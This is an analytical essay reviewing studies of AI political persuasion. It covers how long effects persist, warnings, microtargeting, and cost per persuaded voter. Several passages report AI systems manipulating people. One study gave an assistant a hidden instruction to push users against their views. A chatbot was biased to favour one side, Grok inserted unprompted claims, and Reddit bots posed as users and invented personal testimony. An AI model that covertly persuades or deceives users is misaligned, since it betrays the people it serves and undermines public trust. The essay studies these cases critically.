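A month after the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured on voters lasted more than a month. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate follow-up on donations, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable four and a half months later.

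After one month, 40 percent of the AI's effect remained, and after five to ten months, 14 percent did. If opinions faded at a constant rate, only 1 percent would remain after five months, so most people apparently drift back quickly while a few keep their new opinion. A campaign that held its conversations a month before the election should expect about 5 of an initial 13 points to remain by election day, and one that held them the previous winter should expect about 2.

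### Warnings and distrust

People can resist a chatbot better if they know what it may be trying to do. Orchinik and Rand (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026) showed some participants a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning.

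The 48 percent figure averages the proportional reductions. In points, the average reduction was 2.1 out of an average change of 8.4, or a quarter. The two results differ because the size of the change varied widely between topics and studies, so "between a quarter and a half" is a safer summary. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a similar benefit from an exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training, although the effect was not statistically significant in any single scenario.

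Orchinik and Rand also cite evidence that people who distrust AI are less open to persuasion by it. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-written has not been found, on its own, to make it less persuasive. Its persuasiveness seems to depend instead on whether people suspect a motive. A platform or regulator could require a warning about motives, but a covert operator would leave it out.

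### What to put in the formula

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that is 13.5 points, close to the AI's 13.9 points in the comparison with human experts. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because a conspiracy theory is a factual claim with most of the evidence on one side, and a policy usually isn't.

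For a policy conversation today, a reasonable estimate of the immediate effect is 13 points, with 5 left after a month. For a conversation about a candidate, it is safer to assume about twice the effect of an ad. The trend is harder to estimate. The leading models had an effect of 10.6 points in the 2025 trials and, within about a year, an effect 3 points higher in the experiments against experts. But the later conversations lasted longer, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected people to be persuadable, so some of the increase did not come from the models.

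Reading speed may limit further gains. The AI sent each person about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If this pattern continued, another 2.6 points would take 74 claims in total and, unless the model used fewer words per claim, 16 minutes of reading. Choosing better arguments could get around this limit, and speech or video might too.

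In all these trials, r, the share of people who receive the message, is also close to 1 because the researchers paid everyone to take part. Outside a survey, a chatbot that persuades 20.3 percent of its listeners would need to reach at least two thirds as many people as a video that persuades 13.5 percent to do better than the video. On the minimum wage, it would need to reach at least 43 percent as many. Few people volunteer for a long political argument with a machine. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot work its case into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, it moved opinion only a tenth as much as a single conversation in a paid survey.

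## Does fitting the message to the person add much?

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a different message for each person or small group. A campaign can test several finished ads and show each group the one that worked best on similar people. It can also give a language model someone's age, job and politics and ask it for a message to suit them, or let a chatbot adjust its arguments as the person replies. Choosing among finished ads has sometimes worked much better than showing everyone the same ad. Messages written from personal data have mostly done no better than generic ones at changing opinions, and few trials have isolated the effect of adapting during a conversation.

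All of these methods work only if people differ in which message persuades them most, not just in how easily they are persuaded. If the same ad is best for both young and old voters but shifts the young twice as much, a campaign may want to spend more on reaching the young, but it gains nothing by giving them a different ad.

### Choosing among finished ads

The main evidence on choosing among finished ads comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023). According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first surveyed more than 23,000 people online in 2022. Some read basic information about a policy, and the others each watched one of many video ads. One set of ads supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration reform, and the other opposed a universal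 basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers then trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

The researchers then randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to receive the basic information, the ad with the best overall result, an ad picked at random, or the ad that the model predicted would work best on them. Measuring the effects in this second phase avoided the winner's curse, since the researchers had chosen the ads using results from the first phase. The targeted ads were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single ad, and they also beat the random ads.

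The model used between one and four personal characteristics, such as party, age or ideology, and one worked as well as several. Finer differences between people may not matter, or the first phase may have been too small to reveal them. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 16 groups. With 23,000 people split evenly between two policies, each group would average about 700 people per policy, and the researchers would still have to divide them among all the ads.

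Nearly all of the advantage of targeting came on the issue of immigration. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that reviewed the study, reports that targeting on that issue was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message. Velez and colleagues note that both random and carefully chosen ads moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted ads clearly moved opinion on immigration. This suggests that most of the basic income ads worked on most people, so matching them to viewers could add little. On immigration, perhaps different ads worked on different groups, making the ad with the best average effect a poor choice for many viewers. But if that ad hardly moved anyone, doubling its effect may have added only a point or two.

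A second study by Tappin and colleagues used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person. This targeting did no better than showing everyone one good, pretested ad, though it clearly beat showing people untested ads. In that case, the benefit came from testing the ads, not from fitting them to people.

Smaller studies are also mixed. Harukawa (2021) took five of Donald Trump's ads attacking Joe Biden, used 1,500 people to learn which ad suited whom, and tested the resulting choices on 900 more. The chosen ads had no average effect on partisans but an effect of 7 to 9 points among voters who supported neither party. That second estimate is uncertain. If a third of the 900 were unaligned and half of these saw a targeted ad, the standard error on a yes-or-no question would be almost 6 points.

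Targeting messages by an intuitive grouping, such as gender, can fail to improve results. *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing* analyses a field experiment with messages asking 18,288 customers to put more into their retirement savings. Some messages stressed what customers would lose by not contributing, and others what they would gain by contributing. Sending everyone the loss message would have produced an estimated 829 contributions, compared with 783 from sending the loss message to women and the gain message to men. The gap could be chance, but there is no sign that targeting by gender helped.

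### Writing a new message from personal data

A language model can write a new ad for each person, so a suitable one doesn't have to exist already. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested such messages on 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants first gave up to ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion, party and interest in politics. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for a position on one of four issues. For some people, GPT-4's instructions included one, three, five, seven or nine of their own characteristics, and for others they included wrong characteristics or none. A control group read no message.

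| Issue | Generic message | Tailored message | Tailored to wrong characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The range of effects compatible with the data, calculated from the published significance test, runs from tailoring making a message 3.6 percentage points less persuasive to making it 0.9 points more persuasive. A gain of 0.9 points would be about 14 percent of the generic message's effect. Tailoring to more characteristics didn't clearly help either.

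On NATO, a message tailored to the reader was far more persuasive than one tailored to somebody else, so GPT-4 was doing something useful with the data. But a message written for everyone worked better still. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may be much the same for every reader. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in each group believe, or relied on a stereotype of, say, a Democrat. GPT-4 wrote these messages in July 2023, and a better model could fix the last two problems, but it would not make tailoring useful if one argument is best for everyone.

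Hackenburg and Margetts chose their generic version, which they called the "best message", without testing. A campaign that first tested several generic messages would have a stronger one, and tailored messages would have to outperform it.

Later experiments have not found a clear advantage from personalizing messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages and conversations from a language model moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points in most cases, but neither microtargeting nor interaction clearly beat a single generic message. Dalmiere and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts on ten divisive issues using each participant's profile, and these did no better than a neutral text. With about 167 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, and it did not compare the personalized texts with generic ones from GPT-4.

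One field experiment, Metson's *The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring*, measured actions during a British pressure group's petition campaign. Metson worked with the group to randomly assign 9,293 people on its mailing list to receive no email, a generic email, a tailored email, or a tailored email that explicitly said it had been written for them. All the emails increased signatures. The generic and tailored versions did not differ significantly, but the openly tailored version did substantially better than both. Metson suggests that people took the tailoring as a sign that the organisation was paying attention to them. Strangers might react differently, since the people on the list already had a connection to the group. Hackenburg and Margetts, by contrast, had told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring, because surveys find that voters dislike being targeted.

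### Personality, clicks and ratings

Tailoring looks much more effective when researchers measure clicks or ask people how persuasive a message seems. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz and colleagues describe three advertising experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used Facebook likes to infer whether users were extraverted or open to new experiences, and showed them ads designed for one personality or the other. Matching ads got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

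The main objection is that the researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's algorithm, rather than random assignment, determined which people within them saw each ad. Braun and Schwartz described the same problem in platforms' A/B tests. Suppose half of an extraverted audience buys 3 percent of the time and the other half buys 1 percent of the time, whichever ad they see. If the algorithm gives the first half two thirds of the matching ad's views but only one third of the mismatched ad's views, the matching ad will sell 40 percent more without persuading anybody.

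Comparing both ads in both audiences removes part of this bias. If one ad always reaches keener buyers, for example, it will do better with introverts and extraverts alike, and the researchers can subtract that advantage. They can't do this if the algorithm finds keener buyers for each ad specifically in the audience that ad was designed for. A system that looks for likely responders might well do that. The experiments show that an advertiser may profit from using matched ads on Facebook, but not how much of the profit comes from persuasion.

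Matz and colleagues (2024) later used ChatGPT to write the messages in four studies with 1,788 participants. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), personalised messages did better on rated persuasiveness and on willingness to pay or donate. Willingness to pay is closer to behaviour than a rating, but neither measures whether people changed their minds about a policy.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for political ads matched to personality. Across four studies, people rated matching ads as slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, but they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad passed the middle of a five-point scale. A candidate's supporter can find an ad very persuasive without changing any opinion,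 so this estimate shouldn't be used to calculate the cost per persuaded voter.

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replotted data from this line of research and found that the gain from personalising was tiny compared with the differences between ads. A campaign would therefore learn more by finding out which ads people like than who is an extravert.

Warnings seem to do little to reduce the higher ratings people give matching ads. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that people still preferred matching ads when a pop-up told them about the targeting. This is compatible with Orchinik and Rand's finding that warnings protect people against chatbots, because Orchinik and Rand measured changes in attitudes rather than ratings of ads.

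### Adapting during a conversation

Every chatbot conversation is tailored to some extent, because the model responds to what the person writes. Researchers can separately test whether giving the model personal data beforehand makes it more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Dalmiere and colleagues report that GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 percent higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. The increase in probability is smaller, since 81.2 percent higher odds would raise a 50 percent chance to 64.4 percent.

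*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites this result as the benefit of giving a model personal data, but the result also includes the benefit of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4 still did better than humans, by a smaller margin that could have been chance. This doesn't show that the data made the difference, because one margin can be statistically significant and another not, even when the gap between them could easily be chance.

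Timm and colleagues ran debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The most successful version combined personal data with invented statistics and had a 51 percent chance of shifting someone's opinion, compared with 32 percent for a written argument by a human. Only 33 people took part, and the two differed in author, format, and use of personal data and invented statistics, so the gap can't be attributed to personal data alone.

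Larger studies have found that personalisation adds little compared with a strong generic prompt, according to the review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). In the British trials with 76,977 participants, it added less than one point on average, less than the gain from telling the model to use facts. *Sensed but Not Told* also describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for charitable donations. These changes affected trust and empathy, but did not consistently affect donations.

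Deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold long, personal conversations to reduce prejudice, is expensive and can't reach everyone. Two trials tested whether software could do this work. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss transgender rights with Americans in terms of each person's own moral values. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a social media chatbot on the same subject. Even if software can do this work, researchers would have to compare a tailored conversation with a generic one of the same length to show that tailoring is the reason.

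### What five groups cost

Having a model tailor its messages adds almost no cost if the messages aren't tested. Finding out which message is best for each group is expensive, because every group needs its own test. If a fixed number of subjects is split into G equal groups, each message gets 1/G as many subjects in each group, so keeping the same precision takes G times as many people.

Suppose a campaign has twelve free ads and $250,000, enough for 100,000 test subjects. In the earlier calculation, the winner of a single test had an expected effect of 1.68 points. If the campaign instead divides voters into five equal age groups and looks for a winner in each, each ad gets about 1,670 subjects per group rather than 8,300 overall. Measuring each group as precisely as the whole electorate would require 500,000 subjects and $1.25 million.

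Whether targeting helps at the original budget depends on how similarly the groups respond. The table applies the earlier selection formula to different correlations between an ad's effects in any two groups. The spread of the ads' average effects across all voters stays at 0.47 points, so a lower correlation means a wider spread within each group. Showing everyone the overall winner gives 1.68 points in every row.

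| Correlation between groups | Spread within each group | Separate winner for each group | Winners chosen using all groups' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 1.45 | 1.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.62 | 1.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

If the campaign analyzes each group separately, targeting makes things worse unless the correlation is below about 0.4. At higher correlations, the real differences between groups are too small to offset the added noise. The last column shows a better method, which estimates an ad's effect on young voters partly from its effect on everybody else. In this model, it never does worse than a single ad, provided the campaign knows roughly how similar the groups are. But at a correlation of 0.5 it gains only 0.04 points, and detecting such a gain would take more than 20 million people in each arm of an experiment.

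Nobody has measured this correlation well for candidate ads. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that most political messages have broadly similar effects on different kinds of people, which would put the correlation towards the top of the table. The correlation for Tappin and colleagues' immigration ads is presumably nearer the bottom.

Using AI to write ads saves money if each group needs its own. Twelve ads for each of five groups would cost $900,000 at $15,000 each, and nothing if AI wrote them. But each of the 60 ads would still be tested on only 1,670 subjects. If the tailored ads were no more persuasive on average than generic ones, and varied as much, the winners would have an expected effect of 1.45 points. To match the single generic winner, tailoring would have to make the average ad about 19 percent more persuasive, which is more than the 14 percent at the optimistic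 end of Hackenburg and Margetts' results.

The campaign could avoid the extra testing by finding the most persuasive generic message and having a model rewrite it for each person. This costs almost nothing, but it means relying on the model to predict what persuades each person and having accurate data about them. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to the wrong characteristics were only half as persuasive as generic ones.

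Targeting is more affordable for an organization that campaigns on a policy. If messages differ by 3.4 points, as the language models' policy messages did in the earlier example, a test of twelve messages takes about 1,900 people. Repeating it in five groups takes 9,500 people and costs less than $24,000. The organization can afford that test, but it gains from targeting only if different messages work best in different groups.

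For candidate campaigns, cheaper subjects would improve targeting more than cheaper writing would. At 25 cents each, the $250,000 would pay for a million subjects. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing winners from all the groups' results would give 2.04 points, compared with 1.90 for a single ad. The gain from targeting would therefore rise from 0.04 to 0.14 points. Commercial advertisers can get data this cheaply from their customers' purchases, but campaigns have much less reliable feedback, as David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News.

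## What does it cost to persuade people outside a survey?

Outside a survey, a campaign has to recruit its own audience. Chen and colleagues tried to include that cost, and estimated that persuading one person costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. Almost all of the chatbot's cost is recruitment. The $100 estimate for ads depends mainly on one pessimistic assumption, and a milder version of that assumption lowers it to about $7.

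### Buying a conversation

The estimates start from the survey experiment on tuition fees for undocumented immigrants. Five weeks later, the teacher's video and the chatbot had each raised support by about 5 percentage points, so it takes about 20 conversations to change one person's mind for that long. The 5 points is roughly an average over three related questions. On the tuition question itself, the lasting effect was 7 points, and using that figure would lower every estimate by almost 30 percent without changing their order. Chen and colleagues call each changed mind a vote, although they measured opinions about a policy rather than votes.

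The researchers priced three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to chat with an AI. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything. In March they ran new ads offering a $1 gift card, and 102 people typed at least one message. They also priced hiring people on Prolific, the survey website, at about $2.39 a conversation. The third row of the table applies a stricter definition of a conversation to the gift card campaign.

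| Recruitment method | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads with a $1 gift card | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Gift card, at least two messages typed | 73 | $3.67 | $73 |
| Prolific | – | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, or 1 to 2 percent of each total. If the model were free, the $74 would fall to $73. Cheaper AI would therefore barely reduce these totals, though a more persuasive or more inviting AI could reduce them more.

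Counting a single typed message as a conversation sets a low bar. Of the 248 people who took part in the gift card campaign, 59 percent typed nothing, including at least 66 who claimed a card. If a conversation requires at least two messages, the gift card saves no money. Two is still fewer than the four messages the typical survey participant sent, so assuming that these conversations have the survey's full 5-point effect probably overstates their effect.

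### Buying a view

Chen and colleagues put the price of ads at 5 cents a view, based on the $50 per thousand views that campaign practitioners gave them for the 2024 election season. If each view had the survey's lasting effect of 5 points, persuading one person would cost $1. But people at home watch ads differently from survey participants, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the effect would remain in a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduces the effect to 0.05 points and raises the cost to $100 per person persuaded.

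At that ad price, the cost per persuaded person is $1 divided by the share of the effect that remains. According to Google's figures, these ads cost much less, at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Effect of one view (points) | Cost at $50 per thousand views | Cost at Google's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert) | 0.05 | $100 | $5 to $16 |
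| 2.1% | 0.10 | $48 | $3 to $8 |
| 14% (median expert) | 0.70 | $7 | $0.39 to $1.16 |
| 60% (highest expert) | 3.00 | $1.67 | $0.09 to $0.27 |

Ads match the cheapest chatbot if just 2.1 percent of their effect survives. At the experts' median, they are about seven times cheaper.

There is a good case for the pessimistic figure of 1 percent. In Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, campaign contact had close to zero effect on candidate choice, and practitioners are poor at predicting which messages persuade. The estimate of $200 per vote for television advertising also implied that showing an ad once at home has about a hundredth of the effect of showing it in a survey. The median, 14 percent, implies implausibly low costs. At that rate and Google's prices, $1 million would change the minds of between 0.9 million and 2.6 million people, and campaigns would surely have noticed.

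On the other hand, the lowest of twelve guesses is bound to be extreme, and the evidence for near-zero effects comes from contests between candidates. Effects were much larger for ballot measures. Chen and colleagues also counted some of the fading twice. They asked the experts about the effect one day after viewing, so the experts' percentages already allowed for a day's fading, but then applied the percentage to an effect that had been fading for five weeks.

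They applied no discount to the chatbot. This is partly fair, because anyone who replies has received the message, and the recruitment cost already includes the people who ignored the invitation. But the transcripts suggested that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants who know they are in a scientific study may see the AI as neutral, while people elsewhere may be more suspicious of it.

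For the cheapest chatbot to beat ads that cost $50 per thousand views, the share of its effect that survives outside the survey must be at least 48 times the ad's share. If 1 percent of the ad's effect survives, at least 48 percent of the chatbot's must. If 14 percent of the ad's effect survives, the chatbot can't beat the ad. Newer models moved opinion 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as a video, which would lower the required ratio to between 21 and 32 if that advantage lasts as long as the effect itself.

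The ad prices also come from different seasons. The $50 is an election-year price, while Chen and colleagues bought their Meta ads in February and March of 2025, with no national election near, and paid $12 to $14 per thousand accounts reached. If Meta ads also cost $50 per thousand, the chatbot would cost $265 per persuaded person without a gift card and $115 with one. With low ad prices throughout, video ads would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded person, even under the 1 percent assumption. At election-year prices, only recruitment through Prolific, where the price doesn't depend on the ad market, still costs less than video ads.

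The published version of Chen and colleagues' paper, as Hedrih reports it, has almost the same range, $48 to $75. They chose assumptions that favour the chatbot because they wanted to know whether chatbots threaten democracy, and for that question it is safer to overestimate the chatbot and underestimate the alternative. Even so, they found no great threat. But a campaign deciding what to buy needs a best estimate for both options, and the evidence so far favours ads.

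### How many people can each method reach?

Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost about $263,000 and change about 5,500 minds, spread across the country. Only about 165 of those changed minds would be in a state with 3 percent of the population. A campaign could exhaust the cheapest source of conversations before it noticeably affected a close state.

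Meta has far more users, but few accept the invitation. The gift card ad reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations of at least two messages, or about one for every 113 people. At that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds, for roughly $4.2 million. Chen and colleagues suspect that other senders would get a lower rate, because people are more willing to answer a university.

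For comparison, YouTube estimates that a month of its ads could reach 42 million people. If the ads shift opinion by 0.05 points, they would change 21,000 minds for $2.1 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that ads are much easier to scale, though by their own figures the chatbot changes more minds in total. The average effect per person reached is nearly equal, at 0.044 points for an invitation to chat, including everyone who ignores it, and 0.05 for an ad. If the ads instead had the experts' median effect, they would change 294,000 minds and clearly have the advantage in scale.

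Requiring people to volunteer reduces a chatbot's effect about as much as the largest discount reduces an ad's. In the cost formula, *r*, the share of people who receive the message, is only about 0.009 on Meta. Getting one person in 50 to accept an invitation would therefore increase the overall effect more than doubling *a*, the effect on those who listen.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

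A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone, because it could tell the model to favour one side when talking to its existing users. Something like this happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler version would work, in the first long field experiment of its kind.

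Researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, although the study paid participants. After four weeks to get used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income. The other 1,738 used an ordinary assistant, and 632 of these had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

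The instruction allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a discussion of jobs or taxes. A second model checked the closing paragraphs of replies and removed insertions that seemed forced. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and because everyday questions about money give many chances to mention it.

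The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for payments of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 points with the conversation. The 95 percent interval for the covert effect runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys found no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

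This is partly because many people never saw the message. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and a set of suggested topics to the home page. Exposure rose to 60 percent by the end. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

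Exposure explains only a small part of the tenfold gap, however. Among people who encountered the assigned argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. Perfect exposure would therefore have doubled the covert effect, leaving it at about a fifth of the open conversation's. The passages about basic income were typically 54 words per conversation. An exposed person read roughly 130 to 200 of these words over eight weeks, not far short of the 212 words in the open chat. Reading the argument in fragments, during conversations about something else, seems to have removed most of its effect.

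Timing also affects this comparison. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last read about basic income weeks earlier. In earlier trials, about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same is true here, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14, or from ten times the covert effect to four. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, though that group may differ from the others in relevant ways. A follow-up planned for four weeks later could have shown how fast each effect fades, but Velez and colleagues cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

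They also report that people whose conversations offered more openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages and were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't increase persuasion. Even if persuasion were proportional to the number of messages, the most exposed third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the least exposed third, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 0.04.

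The experiment was expensive for what it could detect. Participants could each earn up to $56 during the treatment period, for a total of up to $177,000, not counting the cost of recruitment, software and models. The experiment would have needed more than twice as many people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. An AI company testing the same thing on its own users would not have to pay for participants or the service.

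### What would a more forceful chatbot do?

Users noticed even this restrained effort. Compared with the ordinary assistant's users, those in the covert group were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.12 more likely to call it biased. They were also 0.11 less willing to recommend it and 0.11 less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did, and they didn't use it less during the study, when they were being paid.

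People rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher on how much it was trying to persuade them. It was about ten times as persuasive as the covert messages and about twelve times as noticeable, so persuasion and suspicion rose roughly in proportion. This makes it less likely that some level of pressure works well and goes unnoticed. But the study tested only two levels, and its consent form told participants they might see persuasive material, a warning ordinary users haven't had.

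Velez and colleagues also reran 437 opening messages from the covert group's conversations, this time instructing the model to persuade openly. A reward model trained on human preferences scored these open replies lower than the covert ones. When the open reply mentioned basic income, the covert reply scored higher 80 percent of the time. A company that persuaded users more openly would presumably lose some of them to competitors.

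For a manipulator, a more promising approach is to wait until users raise a subject and then give them a biased answer. Velez and colleagues ran a separate test close to this in the third week of the study. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so it did not have to change the subject. The assistant either gave a balanced account or quietly favoured the positive side. The biased version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of the covert basic income messages.

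This test still guaranteed the conversation by paying participants. Velez and colleagues gave the model only a written instruction. A company could also train it to persuade, which worked well in the British trials, or have it draw on biased sources, so their result is a poor guide to what a determined company could achieve. However, they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election than on basic income.

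### Do people bring politics to chatbots?

According to the exposure argument, persuasiveness is no longer the main obstacle to mass persuasion by AI. Chatbots already change minds when people listen, so making them more persuasive matters less than whether political conversations happen at all. For this reason, Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to sway election results soon and worries more about the slow erosion of trust in institutions. Velez and colleagues' results partly support the argument, though most of the gap they found came from the message's weak effect on people who received it.

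Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. Of these, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses Anthropic's data from April and May, puts politics at half a percent of conversations, the same share as home furnishing. This figure is much lower than 5.75 percent because it counts conversations by their main topic. Only 3 percent of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

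Interest in politics rises around elections. In eight states with May primaries, the share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4 percent in April to 0.5 percent in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. The rise in November was much larger. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5 percent of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the September share, and about 10 percent touched on politics in a broad sense.

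These percentages can mislead, because persuasion depends on how many people have a political conversation, not on what fraction of all conversations are political. Someone who asks for 200 recipes and one summary of the Senate race counts as one of those people. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), implies an audience of about 21 million people, whose attention no advertiser had to pay for. According to the Free Systems newsletter, which published the Claude analysis, Facebook executives used to defend the company by saying that only about 6 percent of what users saw was political, but many people thought that was enough to matter.

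If every chatbot those 21 million people used gave biased answers, with the same effect as the biased account of social media, average opinion among all adults would move by about 0.013 standard deviations, or a little under 1 percentage point on a question like basic income. The effect on votes for a well-known candidate would probably be much smaller. A shift of that size could still decide a very close contest, but producing it would require all the major AI companies to favour the same side, since one company with a quarter of the audience would have a quarter of the effect.

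It is harder to say how easily these people change their minds. Velez and colleagues expect them to be unusually interested in politics and therefore hard to persuade, in line with Zaller's theory. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also relied on chatbots for races that get little news coverage. Even people who follow national politics closely may know nothing about the candidates for county judge, and there may be no campaign ads to contradict the chatbot. Covert bias would probably be most effective in those contests.

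Chatbots may also mostly tell people what they already think. One West Virginian in the NPR story, who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT, called it "just kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that people may come away more confident without having learned much. That would strengthen existing opinions more than change them, and would not show up as persuasion in most of these experiments.

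### Uninvited arguments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users, and did not tell users or moderators until afterwards.

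In a draft paper, the researchers reported that generic AI comments earned a delta 17 percent of the time. Comments tailored by a model to the user's age, gender, politics and other traits, guessed from past posts, earned one 18 percent of the time. The rate was 9 percent for a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments and about 3 percent for ordinary human commenters. The one-point gap between generic and tailored comments is consistent with most of the evidence on microtargeting. If each comment cost 5 cents to generate, like one of Chen and colleagues' conversations, a delta from a generic or tailored comment cost about 30 cents.

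The comparison with humans is much less reliable. The human figure came from ordinary commenters, many of whom may have written only a line or two, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to answer the same posts. Users also award deltas publicly and may do so out of politeness, and nobody checked what they believed a month later. Some of the AI accounts invented relevant experience, including one that claimed to be a rape survivor and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, so the results don't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of false testimony. In Chen and colleagues' survey, a chatbot that posed as a teacher was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI, but the participants had not come looking for other people's experiences.

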